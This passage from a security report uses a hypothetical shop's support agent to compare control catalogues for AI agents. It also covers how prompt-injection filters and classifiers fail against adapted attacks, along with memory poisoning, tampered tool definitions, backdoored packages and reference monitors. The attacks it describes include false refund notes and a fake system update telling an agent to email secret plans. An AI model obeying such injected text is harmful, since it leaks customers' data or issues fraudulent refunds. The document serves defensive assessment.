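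The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. This division of duties is the guidance's most useful feature for trust boundaries. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) defines an application provider as a company that builds applications for end users on top of models. The company is accountable for the controls in its own infrastructure and in whatever it develops and offers.

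The shop built its support agent on a rented model, so it is an application provider, and the company that rents out the model is a model provider. If the shop had bought a finished agent, it would be closer to an AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* describes the orchestrated service provider role in terms of orchestration platforms, workflow automation and model integration. A vendor that ran the agent's runtime for the shop would probably fit that role.

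Roles help because each side of a boundary between two companies needs its own control. The shop can decide what customer text it sends to the model provider, but only the model provider can restrict which of its own staff read that text. An assessor who records both duties will see that the shop needs evidence from the model provider. However, the role "application provider" covers the whole shop, so the assessor still needs to know which team would fix a fault.

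The five sets of guidance also overlap in places. The Cloud Security Alliance gives application providers and all other providers the same advice for A&A-02, the control that requires independent assessments at least once a year.

Many of the matrix's controls are harder to judge as passed or failed than an AISVS requirement. For example, A&A-01 requires an organisation to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" its audit policies. An organisation with an approved policy that nobody applies meets only part of that control. The Alliance supplies auditing guidelines and a 320-question questionnaire to help with these judgements.

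The Alliance has also compared the matrix with five other frameworks, control by control. Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls each framework already covers in full ("no gap"), in part, or not at all ("full gap"):

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | The Alliance's rating of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
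| ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management systems | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk guidance | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The ratings need some care because the Alliance is grading other frameworks against its own. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act but a better rating. According to Bregkou, this is because 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern general matters, such as physical security and staffing, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. That is reasonable, but the other seven concern AI, and they include AIS-15, the matrix's control on prompt injection. On the Alliance's reading of the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1, an owner who holds that certificate cannot use it as proof of this control.

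### NIST's overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls that predates today's language models. Two of its controls come close to the idea of a trust boundary. SC-7, boundary protection, calls for monitoring and controlling communications at a system's outer edge and at important points inside it. AC-4, information flow enforcement, calls for the system to enforce rules about which information may move where. For the support agent, SC-7 could mean checking all traffic that leaves the shop's network, and AC-4 could mean a rule that keeps one customer's records out of replies to another.

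Neither control specifically addresses text that contains instructions for a model, so NIST is writing overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and proposed five use cases: LLM-based assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

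The most detailed result so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome from past data. NIST (2026) released it in January for discussion at a workshop. The outline starts from NIST's list of attacks on AI and identifies SP 800-53 controls that counter them. It assumes the organisation already has the "moderate baseline", a standard selection of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. It then tailors the guidance to two cases, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants.

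The outline gives full text for only 11 controls, but these show what tailoring does. The entry for SC-7(10), the part of boundary protection that deals with stolen data, covers the risk that attackers will extract training data or other secrets from a model by using it. The shop's main worry is that its agent might put a customer's address in an email to somebody else. The shop could cite SC-7(10) for its own outbound traffic, but it would have to write its own guidance. AC-4 is not in the outline, which may mean little, because NIST calls the list incomplete and AC-4 already belongs to the moderate baseline.

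Another entry, SI-3(8) on unauthorised commands, would mislead an owner who applied it to a language model. NIST suggests that software should parse incoming data for system commands, much as it detects SQL injection. This may suit a model that reads sensor data, but not a language model, because an injected instruction can look like any other sentence in an email.

The shop will probably have to wait for guidance that fits. In January, NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. The volume on agents is to be released last, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft later than the January outline when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026.

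The update did announce that the project, formerly COSAiS, is now called COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Older documents keep their titles, so anyone searching for the overlays will need both names. The abbreviation "SI" is also awkward, because SP 800-53 already uses it for its family of controls on system and information integrity. SI-10, for example, covers validating inputs to any computer system.

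### Identifiers for threats and other catalogues

An identifier may name a problem instead of a control. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), numbers its threat categories, and two of them concern boundaries directly. MCP-T4 is a failure to distinguish input from instructions, and MCP-T9 covers poorly designed trust boundaries and privileges. If the shop writes "MCP-T9" beside its mail supplier's server, it has recorded what could go wrong there, but the column for the control is still empty. CoSAI also maintains a broader risk map that links risks to the components of an AI system and to controls that reduce those risks.

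ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the baseline security of AI models and systems, groups its requirements by life-cycle phase, from design to retirement. This order helps a company plan the next step in a project, but it is less convenient for an assessor working from a diagram of a running system, because a single trust boundary can depend on decisions from several phases.

More catalogues are coming. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. The risk list is meant to raise awareness, while AISVS supplies detailed controls for such risks, so an entry in the list, like MCP-T9, is not a named control.

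### How the catalogues compare

| Catalogue | Unit | Testability | Levels | Tied to a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP: AISVS 1.0 | Requirement | High, though the owner sets some of the values | Three | No. Chapters follow topics, and a few match a boundary by chance |
| Cloud Security Alliance: AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Control objective | Mixed. Some controls combine several duties | None for the controls themselves | No. Domains follow topics, with duties split by role |
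| NIST: outline for predictive AI | SP 800-53 control with added guidance | Depends on values that each organisation sets | None of its own. It assumes the moderate baseline | Only for a few controls, such as SC-7. Entries also list life-cycle phases |
| Coalition for Secure AI: MCP threats | Threat | Not applicable, because a threat is not a requirement | Not applicable | Two categories concern boundaries, but they do not name controls |

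AISVS is the best starting point for the support agent because its requirements are specific to AI and an assessor can check them one at a time. The matrix is more useful where the shop depends on suppliers. SP 800-53 covers the ordinary infrastructure the agent runs on, and many auditors know it.

The catalogues in the table organise controls by topic rather than by trust boundary. The OSSASAI draft starts from the boundaries, but it is too little known for a customer or an auditor to recognise its control names. For now, the assessor has to take controls from the catalogues and place them on the system's diagram by hand.

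### Three controls at one boundary

The tool-call boundary between the support agent and the mail company, which requests and results cross in opposite directions, shows how this works.

| Control | Direction | What the shop would have to show | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3 | Agent to mail server | It replaces the agent's credential on a written schedule | Infrastructure team |
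| NIST AC-6, least privilege | Agent to mail server | The credential permits the agent to send replies and nothing more | Administrator of the mail account |
| AI Controls Matrix AIS-15 | Mail server to agent | Something checks returned text for injected instructions before the model reads it | Team that maintains the runtime |

Rotation limits how long a stolen credential remains useful, and least privilege restricts what a thief or a misled agent can do with it. The NIST outline also suggests giving each service its own identity. If the agent shared a login with the shop's newsletter software, the administrator could not reduce the agent's permissions without breaking the newsletter.

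AIS-15 belongs at both the incoming-content boundary and the tool boundary. Customers' emails are the obvious route for an injection, but a filter on the support inbox does not inspect tool results, so the shop needs separate evidence for each boundary.

None of the three controls in this row of the assessor's record checks whether the agent's action is justified, though the row looks complete with three identifiers from three well-known organisations. The mail server doesn't check either, so all three controls could work perfectly while the agent sends one customer's order history to another. The credential would be fresh, the agent would have permission to send replies, and the returned text would be clean.

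The assessor can avoid this mistake by starting with what the receiver wrongly assumes and then looking for a control that would make the assumption true. For the misdirected reply, the control could be approval by an employee, or a rule outside the model that compares the recipient with the customer whose records the agent has read. The assessor can then look for the matching requirement in AISVS, which covers authorisation while the agent runs and human approval of high-impact actions. If no catalogue has a suitable identifier, the shop can make up a name, as long as it also records the control's place, owner and check.

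## Controls on content, stored data and components that enter the system

The support agent takes in customers' emails, the notes and records it retrieves, and models and software from other companies. A control on any of these may be deterministic or probabilistic, which affects what an assessor can conclude from finding it.

A deterministic control applies a rule that can be stated completely in advance. For example, a signature check accepts a file if the signature matches and rejects it otherwise. An assessor can read the rule, confirm where it runs, and test it by changing one byte of a signed file and checking that the system rejects the file.

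A probabilistic control catches only some of what it looks for. A classifier that searches emails for prompt injections is probabilistic even if it always gives the same email the same score, because nobody can list in advance the emails it will miss. Inspection can show that the classifier is installed, but measuring how well it works requires testing, and the result depends on which attacks the testers try.

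Deterministic controls are easier to verify but not always more useful, because a system can perfectly enforce a rule that has little to do with the danger.

### Incoming content

Anyone who knows the support address can email text to the shop's model. The shop can apply several controls to such an email, in roughly the following order.

The first control is sender verification. The sending domain adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and the shop's mail server checks it against a key that the domain publishes. If the check passes, the runtime can match the address to a customer account with some confidence. The check catches most forged addresses, but it doesn't show that the text is safe, because an attacker can send correctly signed mail from a domain they own or from the account of a customer whose password they have stolen.

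OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, the pre-release index, lists schema validation and length caps, which limit the form and size of incoming data. A schema defines the form data must take, such as an order number of exactly eight digits, and the runtime rejects anything else. This works well for the fields of a web form, but the body of an email is free text, so only the length cap applies. The cap limits the cost of a flood of long messages but doesn't stop an injected instruction that fits in one sentence.

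Text normalisation converts different encodings of the same character to a single form, maps look-alike characters to a common one and removes invisible characters. It has to run before the filter so that the filter, the model and any employee who reads the email all work from the same text. It doesn't stop an instruction written in plain English, and aggressive mapping of look-alikes can garble names in other alphabets. It also doesn't process text inside a screenshot, and OWASP lists checking text while ignoring images and audio as a common mistake.

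These three controls are deterministic, and an assessor can confirm each with a few test emails. None of them can distinguish a request for help from an instruction to the model, and the controls designed to do so are all probabilistic.

An injection classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model that scores each email for signs of an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the runtime blocks the email or passes it to an employee. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more emails from honest customers. The shop can rely on the instruction hierarchy as well, the training that teaches a model to rank the operator's message above other text. The runtime can also put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. An inspection can make this control look more reliable than it is, because the runtime adds the markers every time but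 the model may not always follow the instruction.

### How well injection defences work

Results for these defences depend heavily on whether the attacker has adapted to the target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how large the difference can be. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings in which an agent handles tasks such as office work and banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

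CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. An owner who had seen only the first result would have believed that the same model resisted about nine attacks in ten.

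Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 defences that other researchers had published, some against injection and some against jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden output from a model). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives three results from AgentDojo.

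| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developers train the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Classifiers did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

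These figures do not predict how many injections would get past the shop's filter. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources, and their automated attack received the classifier's score after every attempt. A stranger who emails the shop sees at most a reply. However, the human participants also had limited information and feedback, and together they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, so the shop can't rely on its filter to stop a determined attacker.

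*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhan and colleagues that examined eight injection defences and bypassed each one more than half the time with attacks adapted to it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the developers of several defences had never tried such attacks. When a supplier quotes a detection rate, the assessor should therefore ask who chose the attacks and whether the testers could change those that failed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which tries each injection as written and then revises the ones that fail.

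Retraining a filter on the attacks that beat it can stop those attacks, but it can also make the filter flag more harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on its own attack pages, which contained malicious pop-ups. The share of attacks that compromised an agent operating a computer fell from 91.5% to 0%. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%, and for an agent working in a browser it rose to 76.7%.

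Nobody has shown that these rates carry over to email, but they give a sense of scale. If the shop received 1,000 honest emails a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would hold back 11, and 38.9% would hold back 389. At the higher rate, employees would be reading much of the inbox themselves, the work the shop bought the agent to do. A detection rate is therefore of little use to an assessor without the false-alarm rate.

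A rule can work much better when the defender knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for deterministic controls, but the task suited them because code can search a reply for a known secret. Detecting injected instructions is harder, since nobody has written a rule that recognises every sentence a model might take as an instruction.

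### What an imperfect filter is worth

Defenders reply that an imperfect filter is still worth having, because it makes attacks take more effort and the attempts it catches warn the owner that somebody is trying. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They describe detectors as a limited but useful component, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

The best evidence on how much effort an attack takes comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants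 succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That is roughly one success in 200 attempts for one model and one in 12 for the other, so the choice of model can make an attacker's work considerably harder. The rates are averages over people of very different skill, and an expert would need fewer attempts. But participants saw the conversation before writing their attacks, which few real attackers could do. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The models will also have changed since. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August.

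A classifier's warnings help detect an attack only if somebody looks at them. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging suspicious inputs, and series of them, as part of the normal process for detecting incidents. Two hundred strange emails in a week would stand out in the shop's log. If the runtime deletes whatever the classifier flags without logging it, the attacker can keep trying without the shop noticing.

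However, an attacker may not need to practise on the shop, because anyone can rent the same model and rehearse in private. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. An attacker who has prepared this way might send the shop only one email. Detection therefore helps most against careless or opportunistic attackers, who may well be most of those a small shop faces, and least against those who could do the most damage.

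The assessor should record a classifier along with its threshold, its measured rates, the date of the test and the person who reads its alerts. The classifier can't make the receiver's assumption true, because some text containing instructions still reaches the model. The limits on what a misled agent can do have to deal with those instructions.

### Stored memory and retrieval

Deterministic controls can do more for stored data, because the shop decides what data it keeps and who may read it. The agent may retrieve something that the person it is serving has no right to see, or something false. *Model Memory and Storage*, an early OWASP draft, covered both dangers in one requirement that nobody should be able to retrieve data about other users or inject false records for them.

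Isolation is the simplest protection. The runtime gives each conversation its own working memory and clears it at the end, so text from one customer's email cannot remain in the model's input when the next email arrives. If a supplier keeps several companies' records in one database, it must also separate these tenants, either by giving each its own index or by labelling every record with a tenant number that the software always checks. SC Media describes leaks between tenants that share a vector database as a growing concern.

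The most important control on the shop's own data store is an access check at retrieval. The runtime takes the customer's identity from the verified email address or a login, never from anything the model writes, and adds it to the search as a filter. The store then gives the model only that customer's records and the help articles that everyone may read.

With this control, an injected instruction to reveal another customer's address fails because the address never reached the model. The control would also prevent the misdirected order history described earlier, because an agent answering one customer would not have another's history to send. An assessor can test the control by searching as one customer for a phrase that appears only in another's record.

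Access checks usually fail because they miss a second route to the same data. For example, the shop may filter its similarity search but not its keyword search or its cache of earlier answers. Control CCC.Vector.CN03 from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires access checks on every query path. These checks also depend on receiving the correct identity, so weak sender verification undermines them. An instruction in the system message to discuss only the current customer's orders can't replace access checks, because the model may not follow it.

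People who cannot query the vector store may still be able to get information from it. The store keeps embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* warns that someone who obtains embeddings, prompt logs or caches may be able to work out sensitive information from them. The shop should protect all three as carefully as the original emails.

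Access checks don't catch false records. The false note the agent saved on Monday about a manager's approval for refunds concerns the right customer, so the filter lets it through. Another FINOS control, CCC.Vector.CN01, checks that embeddings are structurally and numerically valid before they enter the index, but a false note still produces a valid embedding.

Some guides recommend screening stored text again before the model reads it. *Orchestration / Agent Memory*, a reference page on AI security, advises passing all remembered content through the same filter as new input. This is sensible because the filter may have improved since the text was stored, and the agent may have reworded what it read. But an injection classifier is designed to detect instructions, so it can miss a false statement such as "A manager approved this refund", which it has no way to verify.

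Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, helps here. When the agent saves a note, the runtime attaches a source label, such as "unverified email, Monday", that the model cannot edit. If a note combines several sources, it takes the label of the least trusted. Software outside the model can then apply a rule, for instance that only a record from the staff system counts as approval for a refund. *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that defences that survive adapted attacks tend to depend on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as the text's provenance.

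Provenance labels lose most of their value if the runtime only shows them to the model. The system then has an accurate record that the content came from an unknown source, but relies on the model to draw the right conclusion. An assessor who finds the labels should ask which piece of ordinary software reads them and which actions it blocks as a result.

The shop can also store less data. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that the system no longer needs. If the agent deletes its notes when a case closes, a false note has less time to do harm and a thief finds less to steal. But the agent also forgets things a returning customer might expect it to know.

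### Third-party components

The shop's agent depends on software packages, a rented model and the mail company's MCP server. Most controls on these components are deterministic. They confirm where a component came from or whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe.

To create a digital signature, the publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher then encodes the fingerprint with a private key. The shop's software computes the file's fingerprint itself and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the publisher's. OWASP lists this check for both model deployment and model loading, since someone could replace the file in between.

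A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the publisher is honest or still controls the key. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that in March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models. Stolen release credentials can also defeat a signature check if they let the thief sign files or trigger a build that signs automatically. Signing also cannot reveal a fault that was in a model from the start. Scanners look for malicious code or planted behaviour in model files, but their detection is probabilistic.

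Pinning protects against unexpected changes. The shop records the exact version of each package, preferably with its hash, and its build system rejects anything else. OWASP warns against labels such as "latest", which can later point to a different file. The backdoored LiteLLM versions were available for about three hours, so a company that had pinned an earlier version and did not update during that time would not have installed them. But a pinned package also keeps any weaknesses it already has. The named owner is therefore as important as the pin, because somebody has to check each new version and decide when to move to it.

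When a supplier announces a problem, a bill of materials lets an organisation search one list instead of every machine, but it does not prevent problems by itself. An assessor can compare the list with what is running, and any component that appears in only one of the two needs an explanation. OWASP's *AI-Assisted Secure Coding*, an appendix on artefacts that AI tools generate, similarly notes that checks will miss things if they rely on incomplete records of origin.

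The rented model is harder to control in this way because the shop never receives the model file and so has no signature to check. The shop can ask the provider for a fixed version and notice of changes, and can repeat its own tests after each change, but it relies on a contract rather than a technical check.

An MCP server describes its own tools to the agent. Each definition contains the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, and the model reads these when it decides what to call. A supplier who changes a definition can therefore change the agent's behaviour. The control is to store a hash of every definition when an employee approves it. The shop's software computes the hashes again before use and blocks any tool that is new or whose definition has changed until somebody approves it. OWASP lists failure to repeat this check between calls as a common mistake.

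If the mail supplier added a tool for reading the inbox, this control would catch it before the agent used it. The control works less well if the supplier changes its tool definitions every week, because employees soon start approving the changes without reading them.

The hash covers the tool's definition but not the program behind it. A supplier can leave the description of its "send email" tool unchanged while changing the server to keep a copy of every message. Something close to this happened with postmark-mcp, an MCP package whose publisher, according to Help Net Security, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data. If the shop runs such a package on its own machines, it can pin a version it has reviewed. If the supplier hosts the server, the shop cannot see the change and can only limit which messages it hands over and what the server's credentials allow.

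## Controls on tool calls, outbound traffic and administration

Some injected instructions will get past any filter, so the shop also has to limit what its agent can do after reading one. Most of the controls that do this are between the model's request and the service that acts on it, and a refund request passes through nearly all of them.

Suppose a customer writes that a £140 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, and the model writes a tool call that would have the payment service refund £140 to the card used for the purchase.

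### Identity and permission

The payment service first has to identify who is making the request. The agent should have its own identity rather than use the login of the employee who set it up. Otherwise, the payment records would attribute the refund to the employee, and the shop couldn't revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee too.

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a set of facts, including the software it consists of, the program now running and its current task. In the scheme OpenAI describes, each request starts a task with its own token, a piece of data that other software accepts as proof of permission. The runtime exchanges that token for a narrower, short-lived credential. In the coffee machine example, the credential might permit refunds on only that order and expire after ten minutes, so a thief who copied it could do little. The credential should also stay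 out of the model's input, because an injected instruction can't extract a secret the model has never received.

A valid credential doesn't establish that this refund is allowed, so OWASP's pre-release inventory also lists authorisation covering the tool, its parameters, the resource it affects and the range of data involved. For this refund, the software checks that the order belongs to the customer whose address the shop has verified, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase.

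The shop can design the tool so that the last check is unnecessary. If the payment service always refunds the original card, the tool needs no destination field, and a misled model cannot use it to send the refund to an attacker's bank account.

### A policy decision the model cannot override

Some of the shop's rules depend on more than the tool call. For example, the shop may refuse to refund an order twice, cap the total it refunds in a day, and require an employee's approval above £100. The shop can enforce such rules with a reference monitor, which is software that every action must pass through and that the agent cannot alter.

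The model's output must not be able to override the monitor's decision. OWASP names this principle in its inventory and lists violations of it among the common mistakes. Violations can be hard to spot. Suppose the refund tool has a "manager approved" field, the model fills it in, and the policy allows any refund marked "yes". The rule is in code and runs every time, but the model's output determines the result. An assessor can find this fault by tracing every fact the policy uses back to its source. The model may supply the order number, but the price, earlier refunds and approval should come from the shop's own records.

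Someone has to turn the shop's written policy into rules that software can apply. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues) describes a system that compiles policy documents into guard code before deployment and runs the relevant guard before each tool action. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an approach that also applies fixed rules before a tool runs, and contrasts it with AgentGuardian, which learns its access rules from records of earlier runs. Learned rules can cover attacks that nobody anticipated, but they lack the guarantees of fixed rules.

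*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model that reads the whole conversation and checks each tool call that would change something against a checklist. The second model then allows the call or blocks it with a message that names the missing step. It can check conditions that are hard to express in code, such as whether the agent first offered the customer a replacement. However, it reads the same email as the first model, so an attacker may be able to mislead both.

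OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks on similar grounds, and says an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The shop could enforce its money limits in code and use a second model to flag odd cases for an employee.

### Approval for one exact action

The refund is above £100, so the runtime pauses and asks an employee. The way it records the answer matters a great deal.

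Suppose the employee approves a £140 refund for a broken coffee machine, but the runtime records only that the agent may issue one refund. Before using this permission, the agent reads another email containing an injected instruction and requests a £900 refund on a different order. The runtime finds an unused approval and lets through a refund nobody had examined, without the attacker having to forge anything.

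To prevent a tool call from changing after it is approved, the runtime can store the approval with a hash of the exact call. For a refund, the hash covers the order, the amount and the task. Just before execution, the runtime hashes the call it is about to run and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. It also deletes each approval after one use so that the agent can't repeat the refund.

An approval for exactly the right action can still become outdated. By the next day, the shop may have sent the customer a replacement, or a colleague may have issued the refund by phone. OWASP therefore recommends tying each approval to exact parameters and making it expire quickly, but lets the owner set the period. The shop should start that period at the moment of approval, since a request that arrives overnight may wait hours for an employee.

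The employee also needs accurate information. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not only the name of a familiar service. The runtime should build this display from the tool call and the order record, because a summary written by a misled model could describe a fraudulent refund as routine.

### Execution and outbound traffic

After approval, the runtime sends the refund to the payment service. This step needs little isolation because the work happens on another company's computers. If the customer attached a photograph of the broken machine, opening it needs more isolation because a malicious file can take over the program that opens it.

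A sandbox limits damage by restricting the files, network connections and other programs that software can reach. The image viewer could run in a container that holds only the one photograph and has no network access. OWASP also lists limits on each tool's memory, processing and running time. OpenAI warns that an agent's runtime does not inherently provide a sandbox. Isolation depends on the environment where the runtime operates, so the assessor has to examine that environment.

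The next limit is egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a system may send data to. The network blocks all outbound traffic except to a short list of destinations. For the support agent, these would be the payment service, the mail company and the model provider. The network should also block the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a program on a rented cloud machine can often obtain credentials. OWASP lists allowing access to this address and failing to log outbound traffic among the common mistakes.

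An allow-list of servers doesn't control who receives the agent's email, because the mail company's server has to be on the list and will deliver to any address. The shop therefore needs a separate rule on the mail tool, for example that replies go only to the verified address of the customer whose records the agent has read. The allow-list also can't stop the leak through an image link described earlier, because an employee's browser makes that request from outside the agent's environment, so the admin console has to block remote images.

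### The log entry and the outcome

The shop needs a record that links the customer's email to the money that left the shop's account. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals and policy decisions, and the result. Sensitive content should be reduced or redacted. OWASP adds the parameters and the identifiers that link entries across sessions, and calls for tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify. The log should also include refused calls, because a series of refused £900 refunds may be the first sign of an attack.

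A log entry that the refund "succeeded" usually means that the payment service returned no error. An outcome check tests whether the actual result matches what the employee approved. Suppose the service issues the refund but its reply gets lost, and the runtime tries again. The customer receives £280, although each request looks correct on its own. Software that compares the total refunded on the order with the approved £140 would find the mismatch. OWASP's inventory calls for containing the error at that point and reversing it where possible. The shop could freeze further refunds on the order and alert an employee.

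### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The shop could try to avoid much of this work by adding "Never refund more than £100 without approval" to the system message. The agent might well obey most of the time, but the instruction is weak evidence for an assessor because it only states what the owner wants and relies on the model to comply.

Adding a rule to a prompt can make compliance worse. *SOCpilot* (2026) measured how often models broke an organisation's policy when planning responses to security incidents. Adding the policy text to the prompt lowered a GPT model's violation rate from 54% to 47% but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. The figures come from one line of prompts, and different wording might have helped Claude. An owner would therefore have to test each combination of model, prompt and policy text, and retest whenever one changed.

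*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a larger benefit from general rules in the system prompt, which reduced violations in risky cases from 286 to 122 of 300. The researchers withheld facts about particular people or items that the model needed to apply those rules, so not all of the remaining violations show disobedience. But real agents also lack such facts. The support agent may not know that a colleague refunded the coffee machine this morning, whereas a rule in code can look it up.

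An assessor can examine the coded rule directly by reading the condition, confirming that every route to the payment service passes through it, and requesting refunds of £100 and £101. Including the limit in the prompt is still useful because it makes the agent less likely to attempt refunds the monitor will refuse, but the assessor shouldn't record the prompt as the control.

### What the rise from 48% to 93% measures

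*Before the Tool Call* states that an external reference monitor raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The figure comes from *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), where it measures something slightly different.

The PCAS system keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with arrows showing which event depended on which. The owner writes rules in a language based on Datalog, a logic language for deriving facts from other facts. Before each action, the monitor checks that action and everything it depended on against the rules. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can try another way.

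Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on six simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, three for an airline and three for a retailer. They picked each task to provoke a particular kind of violation. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted every task five times with the written policy in the prompt, and five times with the monitor in place and no policy in the prompt. That made 90 runs in each condition.

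In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight booked by accident, which the airline's policy doesn't cover, and then describes the same request as a change of plans. The three models together passed 1 of 15 runs with the policy in the prompt and all 15 with the monitor.

The 48% and 93% are rates of task success. Across all six tasks, the agents passed 43 of 90 runs with the prompt and 84 of 90 with the monitor. In the six runs that failed despite the monitor, GPT-5.2 made mistakes such as leaving a passenger off a booking, but none broke a rule that the researchers had written into PCAS, so compliance with those rules was 100%. The 48% does not measure only compliance either. GPT-5.2 failed a return-and-exchange task in three of five runs in both conditions, and the monitor blocked nothing in those runs, so its failures on that task without the monitor were probably not violations.

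The gain also depends on the choice of tasks. The shop should expect a smaller improvement on an ordinary day's requests, because fewer of them would push an agent toward breaking a rule.

In one exception, GPT-5.2 passed the airline booking task in four of five runs with the policy in its prompt but in only two of five with the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's reasoning, and with so few runs the drop may be chance. However, the monitored agent also lacked the written policy, which might have helped it plan. Organizations that adopt a monitor can keep the policy in the prompt as well.

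A deterministic rule can still give the wrong answer if it is given the wrong facts. The retail rules took the original payment method from the order record, but the airline's cancellation rule relied on a helper program to extract the customer's reason from the conversation, and that program could misread it. The shop should therefore base its rules on its own records wherever it can.

The researchers also ran a small injection test with GPT-4.1-mini. A file contained a fake system update with instructions for the agent to email secret merger plans to an outside address. A prompt warning against leaks failed in all five runs, while three configurations of the monitor stopped the attack in all 15 runs.

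PCAS guarantees only that agents follow the written rules, and only if every action passes through the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with help from an AI coding tool, reviewed them by hand, and left the question of whether a policy is complete to future work. If the shop lets its agent issue gift vouchers and forgets to cap them, the monitor will enforce the policy as written, without a cap.

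### Runtime hooks and the two projects called ACS

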